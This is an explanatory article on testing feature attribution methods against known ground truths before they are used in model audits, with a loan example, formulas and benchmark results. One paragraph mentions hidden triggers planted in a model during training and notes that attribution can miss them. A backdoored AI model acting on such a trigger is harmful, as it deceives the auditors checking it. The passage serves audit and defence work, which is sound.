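# Testing feature attribution methods before they are used in audits: which scenarios to require and what a pass shows

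## What does a feature attribution method claim to tell an auditor?

Feature attribution methods score how much each input of a machine learning model contributed to a particular output. They belong to explainable artificial intelligence, a field that exists because the most accurate models are often too complicated for even their makers to understand. Auditors (people who check a model for its developer, a regulator or the public) use the scores to look for things the model should not rely on, such as a watermark on a medical scan, an applicant's race or a secret trigger word. But the scores can be wrong, and an auditor who does not yet know what the model relies on has no easy way to notice. Researchers therefore first test the methods on simple cases where they already know the right answer.

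### One loan, three inputs

A model, for present purposes, is a function that turns some numbers into another number. The numbers going in are its features and the number coming out is its output. Suppose a lender scores applicants like this:

score = 20 + 1 × income − 2 × debt − 8 × district

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and district is 1 for people who live in a certain part of town and 0 for everyone else. The lender grants the loan if the applicant scores 25 points or more. An applicant who lives in the district and has an income of 40 and a debt of 16 scores 20 + 40 − 32 − 8 = 20 points, so the lender refuses the loan.

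How much each feature contributed depends on what one compares the applicant with. Here the reference input, which papers often call the baseline, is a typical successful applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 10 and an address elsewhere, who scores 50. The refused applicant scores 30 points lower. The lower income accounts for 1 × (40 − 50) = −10, the higher debt for −2 × (16 − 10) = −12 and the address for −8 × (1 − 0) = −8. These attribution scores add up to the full difference of −30, a property that the literature calls completeness.

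If the reference is instead all zeros, as in much gradient software, the scores become +40, −32 and −8. Income, which counted against the applicant under the previous reference, is now the largest point in favour. The scores total 0 because the model also gives 20 to somebody with no income, no debt and another address. Neither set of scores contains a mistake. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a heatmap or ranking means little until its user states them.

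### The methods and their formulas

Write f for the model, x for the input under study, x′ for the reference and i for a feature.

The gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes. For the loan formula, the gradients are the weights 1, −2 and −8. This ranks the address first, although it contributed least to the refusal. The gradient also depends on units. If the lender had recorded income in euros instead of thousands of euros, the gradient for income would be a thousand times smaller and every decision would stay the same. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give a similar case with two investments, one returning 1.05 per unit and the other 10. With 100,000 in the first and 1,000 in the second, the next unit of money is better invested in the second, yet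 105,000 of the final 115,000 came from the first.

Gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, converts each slope into a contribution measured from an implicit reference of zero. For the loan, it gives +40, −32 and −8. Multiplying each slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the distance from the reference value x′ᵢ, gives −10, −12 and −8 again.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed, does not rely on the slope at a single point:

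IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′), dα

The method follows a straight line from the reference to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance covered. In practice this takes between 20 and 300 steps. Completeness always holds, apart from the small error of using finitely many steps. In the loan formula the gradient is constant, so each feature's average gradient equals its weight, and the scores are −10, −12 and −8.

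Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. With d features, and v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are "present", the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

A feature's Shapley value is calculated by starting from the reference applicant, swapping in the refused applicant's values one at a time, and averaging the change in score when that feature is swapped in over every possible order. The loan example has six orders, and swapping in the income lowers the score by 10 points in each. The exact calculation is generally impractical beyond about 20 features, because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a framework that connects Shapley values with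 several other methods and provides ways to approximate them. The paper also proves that, among methods that add up one score per feature, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties.

The proof does not specify what it means for a feature to be absent. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the two main options. Interventional SHAP fills in the missing feature without regard to the features that are present. For a linear model, the attribution is then the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean. Observational SHAP fills in the missing feature with what is expected given the features that are present, so knowing that income is low changes the guess about the address.

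LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works by imitation. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple model g (usually a linear one with few terms) to the results by minimising

Σ over copies z of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original and Ω is a penalty on complicated answers. The coefficients of g are the scores. If the copies come from swapping the refused applicant's values for the reference values, the loan formula is already linear in the swaps, and LIME without the penalty finds −10, −12 and −8.

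Occlusion, or ablation, is the most direct method. It replaces one feature with its reference value and subtracts the new output from the old one, f(x) − f(x with x′ᵢ in place of xᵢ). If the refused applicant's income is replaced with the typical income, the score rises from 20 to 30, so income gets an attribution of −10. On images, the method usually slides a grey patch across the picture.

Grad-CAM applies only to image networks with convolutional layers, which turn a picture into a stack of coarse grids, the feature maps A¹, A² and so on, each marking where some visual pattern occurs:

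map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ), where αₖ is the gradient of the class score with respect to Aᵏ, averaged over all positions

Software then stretches the result to the size of the picture. The resulting scores apply to regions, not single pixels, and do not add up to the model's output. The loan model has no such layer, so Grad-CAM does not work on it.

### Why the agreement ends

The methods agree on the loan formula because it is linear. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and two methods that pass the output back through the network layer by layer (LRP and DeepLIFT) all give the same scores on any linear model when the reference is zero. They also proved that a model must be linear for the scores of every group of features to add up to the change caused by removing that group. One number per feature cannot represent interactions between features.

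Hardly anyone needs an attribution method to audit a linear formula. Three very small non-linear functions are enough to pull the methods apart, with zeros as the reference for each:

| Model and input | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan score, measured from the typical applicant | −10, −12, −8 | −10, −12, −8 | −10, −12, −8 | −10, −12, −8 |
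| 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| the smaller of x₁ and x₂ at (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |

The function in the second row, an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so any method that uses only the slope there misses the one feature responsible for the output, which is clearly a failure. The product is harder to judge. Removing either factor reduces the output to zero, so occlusion gives each factor full credit, for a total of 2 when the output is 1. Sarpong and Commey use the same product to show that attributions depend on the reference: measured from (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the first factor 0 and the second 1. For the last row, Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring their own method's answer to the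 Shapley answer is somewhat subjective.

The choice of output matters as much as the choice of reference. Suppose the auditor wants to explain the lender's decision (1 for yes, 0 for no) rather than the score. With any two of the applicant's three disadvantages, the score would still have been at least 28 points and the loan would have been approved. Only all three together lead to a refusal. The Shapley values are therefore −⅓ each, occlusion gives −1 each because repairing any one feature reverses the decision, and the gradient is 0 because a small change to any feature leaves the decision the same. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021), a study of credit-risk models, examines this problem for probabilities, log-odds and yes-or-no decisions, and recommends explaining whichever output the lender acts on. A test of an attribution method has to fix both the output and the reference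 beforehand, because an attribution that looks wrong may be correct for a different output or reference.

### What "important" can mean

An auditor who asks whether the address is important to the loan model could mean any of three things. The output may be sensitive to the address, meaning that a small change to it moves a particular applicant's score. The model may use the address, meaning that changing it alters the output for at least some applicants. Or the address may be informative about the target, which is what the lender is trying to predict. For example, people from the district may repay less often than others, whether or not the formula contains their address.

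One of these can easily hold without the others. The model in the table's second row uses its only feature but is insensitive to it at x = 2. Contribution scores can also fail to show that a model uses a feature. An applicant who lives outside the district matches the reference, so their address gets a score of 0. An auditor who sampled only such applicants would see only zeros for address, even though the model takes 8 points off everyone in the district.

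A feature can also be informative about an outcome even if the model doesn't use it. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit, while observational SHAP gave it some because it is correlated with features in the model. Chen and colleagues call the first "true to the model" and the second "true to the data", and think the choice should depend on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the same distinction for fairness checks. The observational version has some merit there because it can expose a model that relies indirectly on an excluded attribute, through features correlated with it, though Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation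 analysis can do that too.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, raise the opposite case, in which a model uses a feature that has no association with the target (a suppressor variable) purely to cancel noise in another feature. They argue that popular methods give such features credit, and that a high score on sex or race therefore does not prove that the model exploits it, since the model might be subtracting its influence. A score can thus be right about the function even when the auditor draws the wrong conclusion from it. If the auditor asks only whether a formula depends on the address, the relevant meaning is use, and knowing the function is enough. To judge whether the dependence is unfair, or will break down in another town, the auditor also needs to know about the data.

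### Faithful or merely plausible

Faithfulness is how closely an attribution matches what the model uses, and plausibility is how convincing the attribution looks to a person. If the lender tells the refused applicant that debt was the reason, most people will believe it, since debt ought to matter. The explanation is plausible but not faithful, because it leaves out the 8 points for the address.

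Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked the field to distinguish how convincing an explanation is from how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, worse than an obviously bad one. They also warn against measuring faithfulness by how well people work with the explanations. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

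Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any attribution to be perfectly faithful, because every attribution simplifies. They call instead for measuring the degree of faithfulness for each model, task and type of input. Researchers have not agreed on how to do this. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly and each stand-in measure rests on its own assumptions.

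### What auditors look for, and what errors cost

A classic use of feature attribution is to find spurious cues. MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* describes a network that detects cancer in mammograms and performs well, but might be relying on a watermark or timestamp that happens to correlate with tumours. If the attribution misses the cue (a false negative), a hospital could install a detector that fails on scans without the mark, and patients would be harmed. If the attribution points to a cue that the model does not use (a false positive), the developers may discard or retrain a sound model, which costs money and perhaps delays a useful tool.

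A false negative about a protected attribute such as race or sex lets discrimination continue in a model that has passed an audit. A false positive leads auditors to wrongly accuse a lender or employer of discrimination, and engineers may then remove a harmless feature to try to fix the model.

Attributions can also give a person reasons for an adverse decision, which that person may then act on. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict default on loans from the peer-to-peer site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional or observational SHAP, then set up to ten of the top features to the population average, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, because the observational ranking placed some correlated features near the top even though they had little effect in the model. A false positive could lead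 an applicant to work for a year on improving a number that barely affects the lender's score, and a false negative could leave an applicant unaware of the real obstacle and so unable to contest it. Haufe and colleagues point out that even when the reasons are correct, a change that raises the score need not make anyone more likely to repay.

Hidden triggers are words or patterns that someone planted during training to make the model misbehave when they appear. Missing a trigger is worse than raising a false alarm, because a false alarm takes up an investigator's time, while a miss leaves an attacker in control of a model that has passed its audit. Attribution scores only the features of the inputs that the auditor runs, so it cannot highlight a trigger that is in none of them.

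Misses deserve particular attention because many audits report finding nothing, and that conclusion depends on the method's ability to show when something is absent. According to MIT News, Yilun Zhou and colleagues found that every method they studied was better at pointing out a watermark than at showing that an image had none.

### Why a few convincing examples are not a test

Developers often present an attribution method, in papers and on product pages, with a few pictures they chose themselves, in which the highlighted area falls on the object of interest, such as a dog or a tumour. Haufe and colleagues warn that success on selected datasets and models may be coincidence. Even if the pictures were sampled fairly, a few would be weak evidence, because a method that is wrong on 40% of cases would still get five out of five right about one time in thirteen.

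More examples of the same kind would not help much, because the viewer doesn't know the right answer. They can only check whether the map matches their expectation, which is plausibility. Ancona and colleagues show how this can mislead with a handwritten zero, where Integrated Gradients highlighted the empty middle of the digit and occlusion did not. A viewer might well prefer the first map, since an empty middle is what makes the digit a zero. Ancona and colleagues also deleted pixels in the order each map suggested. No viewer could have told from the maps that the occlusion ranking would change the output more for roughly the first 20 pixels and the Integrated Gradients ranking would change it more after that.

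Even an expert can misjudge an attribution. A radiologist may reject a correct one because the model has found a pattern that medicine does not know yet, or accept an incorrect one because it highlights the tumour. When an attribution looks strange, either the model or the method could be at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could think of no empirical evaluation that separated the two, so they turned to axioms. The alternative is to use a model whose correct attribution is known before the method runs, for instance a network whose weights were set by hand.

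## How can a test know the right answer?

Testers can know the correct attribution, called the ground-truth attribution, in advance if they control the data, the model or both. They can design a dataset and train a model on it, alter real data so that only a cue they added predicts the label, or set a network's weights by hand instead of training it. Setting the weights by hand makes the ground truth most certain, but it also produces the least realistic model.

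### Designed data and the Rashomon effect

Suppose a tester draws thousands of squares and circles and trains a network that tells them apart with 100% accuracy. The tester knows exactly how the images relate to the labels, but not which parts of the images the network uses. It might look only at corners, or only at straight edges, because either is enough to tell the shapes apart. Many models of the same kind can be equally accurate while using different information, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If the network uses only the corners but the tester treats the whole shape as the correct attribution, the tester will wrongly fail a method that highlights only the corners.

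Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) produced such a case in *AttributionLab*. They drew one image for each of two classes. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge, and the other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. Both objects in each image counted as designed features. The trained network reached 100% accuracy. They then made two versions of each image, one with only the central object and one with only the object at the edge. The network still got 100% on the edge objects but only 50% on the central ones, which is no better than guessing, so it had apparently learned to ignore the centre.

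This experiment is very small. The network was trained on two images, and 50% means that it got one of two test images right. That is enough to show that a perfectly accurate network need not use the designed features, but it gives little evidence of how often a network trained on thousands of varied images would drop half of those features.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, respond to the problem by making a weaker claim about importance and checking it. Their dataset, BAM, has 100,000 photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with objects such as dogs and backpacks pasted in. Each of 10 kinds of object appears equally often in each of 10 kinds of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. They claim that a dog matters more to the object network than to the scene network,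 but they don't claim to know how much it matters to either.

Yang and Kim checked what each network relied on by removing the objects or the scenes from the images. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's rose slightly from 94.0% to 95.5%. Replacing the scenes with grey cut the scene network's accuracy to 9.8% but did not reduce the object network's. They could also adjust a dog's importance in finer steps by changing how many kinds of scene contained dogs in training. When dogs appeared in every training image of a bamboo forest and in no other scene, removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten kinds of scene, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%.

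An attribution method should reproduce these differences. Yang and Kim took the average score of the object's pixels in the object network and subtracted their average score in the scene network. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference of the pixel-scoring methods. The maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network, barely changed as the dog became less important. Yang and Kim also compared the same region of a picture with and without the object. The original scenery should be more useful to the scene network than the object that covers it, so the region's score should be lower when the object is there. This was true most often for Grad-CAM and the plain gradient. A perfect method need not reach 100%, because removing the object raised the network's confidence for only 86.7% of the images it classified correctly and made little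 difference for the others.

Another of their tests works on any network whose gradients the tester can compute. They adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the output was almost the same with and without it, then checked whether the region's score changed by more than 10%. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the dog a much higher score in over 80% of cases. I would treat this result with more caution than the others, if only because an unchanged output is weaker evidence than it seems.

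 The effects of the dog's pixels may simply cancel out, in which case the network uses them after all.

In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) compute the right answer from the trained model, so they don't have to guess what it learned. Their library, XAI-Bench, draws features from distributions with known formulas, such as bell curves with a chosen correlation, and makes the labels from the features, for instance as a sum with weights 0, 1, 2 and so on. They train a model on this data and calculate its exact Shapley values. This requires knowing what values to expect for an absent feature, given the features that are present. Testers can only estimate this for real data, but here they can work it out from the known formulas.

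These Shapley values describe the model whatever it has learned, but the tester must instead assume that Shapley values are the right answer, and must choose between the observational and interventional versions. The choice affects which method scores best. On a neural network with moderately correlated features, SHAPR, a variant of SHAP designed for correlated features, had a correlation of 0.93 with the observational Shapley values, compared with 0.81 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. breakDown came last, at −0.13, yet it came first on another of the library's measures, which adds features one at a time in the order of their scores and checks whether their effects follow that order. Its lead there was small (0.56, when random scores got 0.53), but a tester who reported only that measure would have recommended the method that agreed least with the Shapley values.

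### Planting the only useful cue

A tester can add a cue to real images or texts and remove every other link between content and label. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), Yilun Zhou and colleagues did this by reassigning the labels. If the model then predicts the labels of new examples better than chance, it must be using the cue, because nothing else in the examples is related to the labels.

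This guarantee holds for any model that passes the accuracy check, but it covers only the cue. The model's output may also depend on other parts of the image, as long as this doesn't lower its accuracy too much, so a score outside the cue is not necessarily a mistake. If the cue is a watermark, the model may need only one letter of it.

### A network that counts colours

In *AttributionLab*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Zhang and colleagues set the weights of several networks by hand instead of training them. The main network takes an image with four patches of different colours on a dark grey background and outputs the colour with the most pixels. Within a patch, each pixel has an even chance of showing the patch's colour or the background, so a method that highlights the whole patch is partly wrong.

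The network has to recognise exact colours, and it does so with the most common building block of neural networks, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Two of these blocks inside a third check whether a whole number x is greater than i:

I₍>i₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

The result is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. To recognise the number N, the network subtracts one such check from another:

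I_N(x) = ReLU(I₍>N−1₎(x) − I₍>N₎(x))

With N = 5, an input of 5 is greater than 4 but not greater than 5, which gives 1 − 0 = 1. An input of 6 is greater than both, which gives 0. Colours on a screen consist of a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so the detector for a colour (R, G, B) adds up three of these checks and subtracts 2:

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

Only a pixel that matches all three values gives 1. Further layers count the matching pixels of each colour, and a final softmax step turns the totals into probabilities that sum to 1. A pixel of the winning colour therefore raises the winner's probability, and the answer key gives it +1. A pixel of any other patch colour lowers that probability and gets −1, while background pixels get 0.

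The tester knows this function completely, but the sizes of the values in the key are still partly a convention. Every coloured pixel adds 1 to the count of its colour, so equal values are justified at that stage. After the softmax, however, a pixel of the runner-up colour lowers the winner's probability more than a pixel of the rarest colour does, yet both are −1 in the key. The key is therefore more reliable on which pixels matter, and in which direction, than on how much they matter.

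Trained networks can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues also added channels that switch on for any colour other than the patch colours and the background, and connected them at random to the counting layers. They call the result the Unseen Data Effect. Pure black, (0, 0, 0), triggers the effect, although it looks almost the same to a person as the background, (20, 20, 20).

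### The pass mark and who reached it

To compare an attribution map with the key, Zhang and colleagues use "soft" versions of three common measures. Write aⱼ for the score of pixel j, scaled so that scores lie between −1 and 1, and gⱼ for its value in the key:

precision = Σ|aⱼ · gⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ|

recall = Σ|aⱼ · gⱼ| / Σ|gⱼ|

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of all attribution that falls on relevant pixels. The remaining share, which falls on pixels known to be irrelevant, is the noise mass. Recall is the attribution that relevant pixels received divided by the attribution they should have received. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.

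In an image with 100 relevant pixels and 400 irrelevant ones, a method might give 50 of the relevant pixels a score of 1 and the other 50 a score of 0.2, for a total of 60, and give every irrelevant pixel 0.1, for a total of 40. Precision and recall are then both 60/100, so F1 is 0.6. If the irrelevant pixels get 0.3 each, precision drops to 60/180 and F1 to 0.43. Zhang and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.5, so the method would pass in the first case and fail in the second.

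A fixed pass mark can be too easy to reach. A map that gives every pixel a score of 1 has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of pixels that are relevant, so it passes whenever more than a third of the pixels matter. Testers can guard against this by running such a map as a control. Zhang and colleagues did so with another hand-built network, which counts the white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder when that count is divided by 30. The constant map and a random map both ranked below all the real methods. Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks) and LRP had close to the best possible precision and recall on nearly every image.

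The colour task separated the methods more. Integrated Gradients failed with black as its reference input and passed with the true background colour. Occlusion also became much more precise with the true background, though it still suffered from having to choose a size for the patch it slides across the image. Integrated Gradients failed more because of the reference than because of the calculation. Black is not a neutral input for this network, so changing a background pixel from black to dark grey alters the output, and it is reasonable for a method that measures from black to give that pixel some credit. In the lab, Zhang and colleagues could look up the colour that is neutral for the network, but an auditor of a trained model cannot, and might well choose black because it is the usual default.

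LIME's result depended on how software divided the image into regions before LIME ran. LIME gives every pixel in a region the same score, so it does well only if the regions match the features the network uses. Zhang and colleagues got noticeably different results with two common segmentation programs, and much better ones with a newer one, Segment Anything.

DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often got the sign wrong, so it did well only if one ignored the sign. An auditor could use it to learn that a loan model considers the address, but not whether the address counted for or against the applicant. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation found most of the pixels in favour of the winning colour and none of those against it, because they start from the winning colour's count, which other colours do not affect. Grad-CAM also lost precision when it stretched its coarse map to the size of the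 image.

### What a failure proves

Zhang and colleagues spell out what follows from a result. Let F be a class of models, A an attribution method and M a measure such as F1. The claim that A is faithful for the whole class, at a pass mark γ, is

M(A(f, D), f, D) ≥ γ for every model f in F

where D is the data. One model that scores below γ refutes the claim. A pass on one model, or on a hundred, does not establish it, since F contains many others.

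A developer whose method fails can still object that the hand-built network does not belong to F, because nobody trains networks that check for exact colours. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they used ordinary convolutional and fully connected layers, made a version with irregular weights, and kept the size realistic. One of their networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, compared with 10 layers and about 1.2 million parameters for a small standard image network. This answers the objection as far as architecture goes, but trained weights may behave differently, so a method could fail here and still work tolerably on the models an auditor cares about. Yang and Kim argue more modestly that a method which fails an easy test is likely to fail harder ones, and they say that passing BAM guarantees nothing about real images.

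A refutation also applies only to the settings used in the test. This test refutes the claim that Integrated Gradients with a black reference is faithful for all image networks, but it does not refute the same claim for a suitable reference. That weaker claim is of little use to someone who has no way to find a suitable reference.

### Testing without an answer key

Hospitals and lenders do not use hand-built networks, and developers usually want to test a method on the model they have. They commonly do this with a perturbation metric, which needs no answer key. Deletion replaces an image's pixels with a reference value, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and records the model's confidence after every step. If the scores are right, confidence should drop sharply early on, leaving a small area under the curve. Insertion starts with an image filled with the reference value and restores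 the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. Sensitivity-N, from Ancona and colleagues, replaces N randomly chosen pixels and checks whether the change in output correlates with the sum of their scores.

The obvious worry is that a half-deleted image looks like nothing in the training data. If confidence collapses, the removed pixels may have mattered, or the strange new image may have confused the model. On a trained network nobody can tell which, but AttributionLab has an answer key. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by F1 and by each perturbation metric, and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated:

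| Task | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, with the Unseen Data Effect | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Colours, without it | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| White pixels on black | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

When unfamiliar pixels disturb the network, the insertion ranking has practically nothing to do with the truth. In the white-pixel task, where black really is the background, replacing a pixel with black removes it and does nothing else, and the metrics are almost perfect. (Zhang and colleagues had to adapt them to a network that outputs remainders, by counting the steps at which the output changed.)

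The exact figures for the colour task are unreliable. The paper also prints the ranks of eight methods, and applying the standard formula to them gives correlations of −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 with the effect and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 without it. The two rows also use different answer keys, one with only the pixels in favour of the winner and the other with all coloured pixels. According to an appendix, the network in the "without" condition keeps the channels that cause the effect. With only eight methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. In every version of the figures, the metrics do worse when unfamiliar pixels disturb the network, but the figures support little more than that.

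### The reference input decides the winner

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that the choice of replacement value can determine which method wins, even for a linear model. In the loan formula from the previous section, replacing the refused applicant's income, debt and address with zero moves the score by 40, 32 and 8 points, so a good ranking puts income first and the address last. If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, with an average of ½, to each value, the score moves on average by half of each feature's weight, or ½, 1 and 4 points, and the best ranking is reversed.

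Picard and colleagues prove the general version for linear models. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE (which covers random parts of the image) get the best possible deletion score when the replacement is zero. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, get the best score when the replacement is added noise. A developer can therefore favor a particular method by choosing the replacement.

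They found the same instability in practice when they ran more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image network with over 2,000 photographs. They replaced pixels in 11 different ways, including grey values, blur-like local averages and noise, and the deletion ranking changed with the replacement. The insertion ranking was much steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, measured by how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. Insertion may be rewarding methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data.

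No existing replacement solved both problems. The ones that removed information most thoroughly also produced the strangest images, and with most of them the network still assigned a class with high confidence when nothing of the original picture was left. Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model does not help. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generator filling in the background will probably add more snow. Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate replacement image for each network, so that the last layer before the output receives only zeros. This balanced the two problems better than the other replacements did, though the computation may not find the best such image.

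### Retraining after removal

Remove-and-retrain trains a new model on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. The tester removes the highest-scoring features from every training example, retrains, and measures how much accuracy falls. A large fall suggests that the features mattered.

But as Yang and Kim point out, the new model is not the one the auditor wanted to know about. The Rashomon effect makes this worse. Suppose a lender's model relies on district, and the data also contain postcode. An attribution method correctly ranks district first, the tester removes it, and the new model reaches the same accuracy by using postcode, so the method scores poorly even though it was right. Liu and colleagues also warn that retraining can mislead when features are strongly correlated. On simulated data modelled on a real set of wine ratings, SHAPR agreed best with the exact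 Shapley values, at 0.95, yet scored 0.55 on remove-and-retrain, lower than the 0.70 for random scores. Remove-and-retrain also takes a lot of computation, because the tester has to compute attributions for the whole training set and train a new model for each number of removed features.

### How developers use these metrics in 2026

Developers still treat a good perturbation score as proof. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports deletion and insertion on 200 test images with a single, blurred reference. Deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave an area of 0.081, against 0.211 for a random order, and insertion gave 0.888 against 0.605. The paper concludes from this that the network relies on the highlighted region. Beating a random order is a sensible minimum, and the gap is large, but the result does not show whether the network relies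 on the fingers or the whole hand. Grad-CAM's maps covered the whole hand and some of the surroundings, while those of its variant Grad-CAM++ stayed close to the fingers, and both clearly beat the random order.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) gives a clearer example, from neural networks that plan delivery routes. Its test alters the location with the highest attribution and checks whether the network's next decision changes. Averaged over six versions of the network, the share of decisions that changed differed by no more than 0.02 between the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, although the three methods highlighted different groups of features. The paper calls them equally faithful. An auditor who wanted to know which group of features drove the routes would get three different answers and could not use the scores to choose between them.

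## Which simple cases should a method get right, and which do common methods fail?

Programmers check software with unit tests, small cases that each exercise one behaviour. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to feature attribution. The benchmark pairs synthetic datasets with networks whose weights were set by hand, like the colour-counting network of Zhang and colleagues. Each pair isolates one way a model can use its inputs. The benchmark contains seven generators of tabular data, two of images and one of text.

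The tabular tests ran each method on 1,000 cases per scenario. Each case had ten features, or twenty in the scenario about cancelling. A second round repeated the tests on trained networks with three hidden layers of 100 neurons and averaged the results of five runs. Two of the methods estimate the same Shapley values. Shapley sampling adds features one at a time in random orders and averages the changes in output, while KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear model to altered copies of the input, much as LIME does.

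The table lists the error on the hand-built network first and on the trained network second. In most rows, the error is the mean squared difference from the answer key. For ignored features, it is the mean squared score of the features that should score zero. The last row has no answer key, so its numbers measure how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. Lower numbers are better, but numbers in different rows can't be compared.

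| Scenario | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling | LIME, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.000 / 0.001 |
| Ignored feature | 0.000 / 0.005 | 0.000 / 0.006 | 62.915 / 0.002 | 0.000 / 0.007 | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.000 / 0.004 |
| Interaction | 0.000 / 0.124 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.089 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.099 / 0.104 |
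| AND | 0.094 / 0.066 | 0.000 / 0.044 | 0.000 / 0.045 | 0.355 / 0.187 | 0.010 / 0.045 | 0.064 / 0.072 |
| OR | 3.287 / 0.066 | 0.000 / 0.034 | 0.000 / 0.033 | 0.352 / 0.180 | 0.010 / 0.034 | 0.064 / 0.063 |
| Cancelling features | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.179 / 0.253 |
| Meaningful zero | 11.899 / 0.953 | 0.000 / 0.345 | 0.000 / 0.351 | 0.000 / 0.301 | 0.000 / 0.218 | 0.000 / 0.247 |
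| Jump in the gradient | 1.896 / 96.579 | 1.896 / 17.943 | 1.896 / 17.510 | 2.089 / 4.652 | 0.825 / 0.999 | 1.972 / 55.196 |

### Weighted sums and ignored features

The easiest function is a weighted sum like the loan formula, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where feature i should get an attribution of wᵢxᵢ if the baseline is zero. Every method in the table returned these values without error on the hand-built network. A second version of LIME, with a penalty that shrinks its coefficients, had an error of 0.005. Traditional credit scorecards are weighted sums, so an auditor could meet this case in practice, but the test is mainly useful for catching mistakes in the code or settings.

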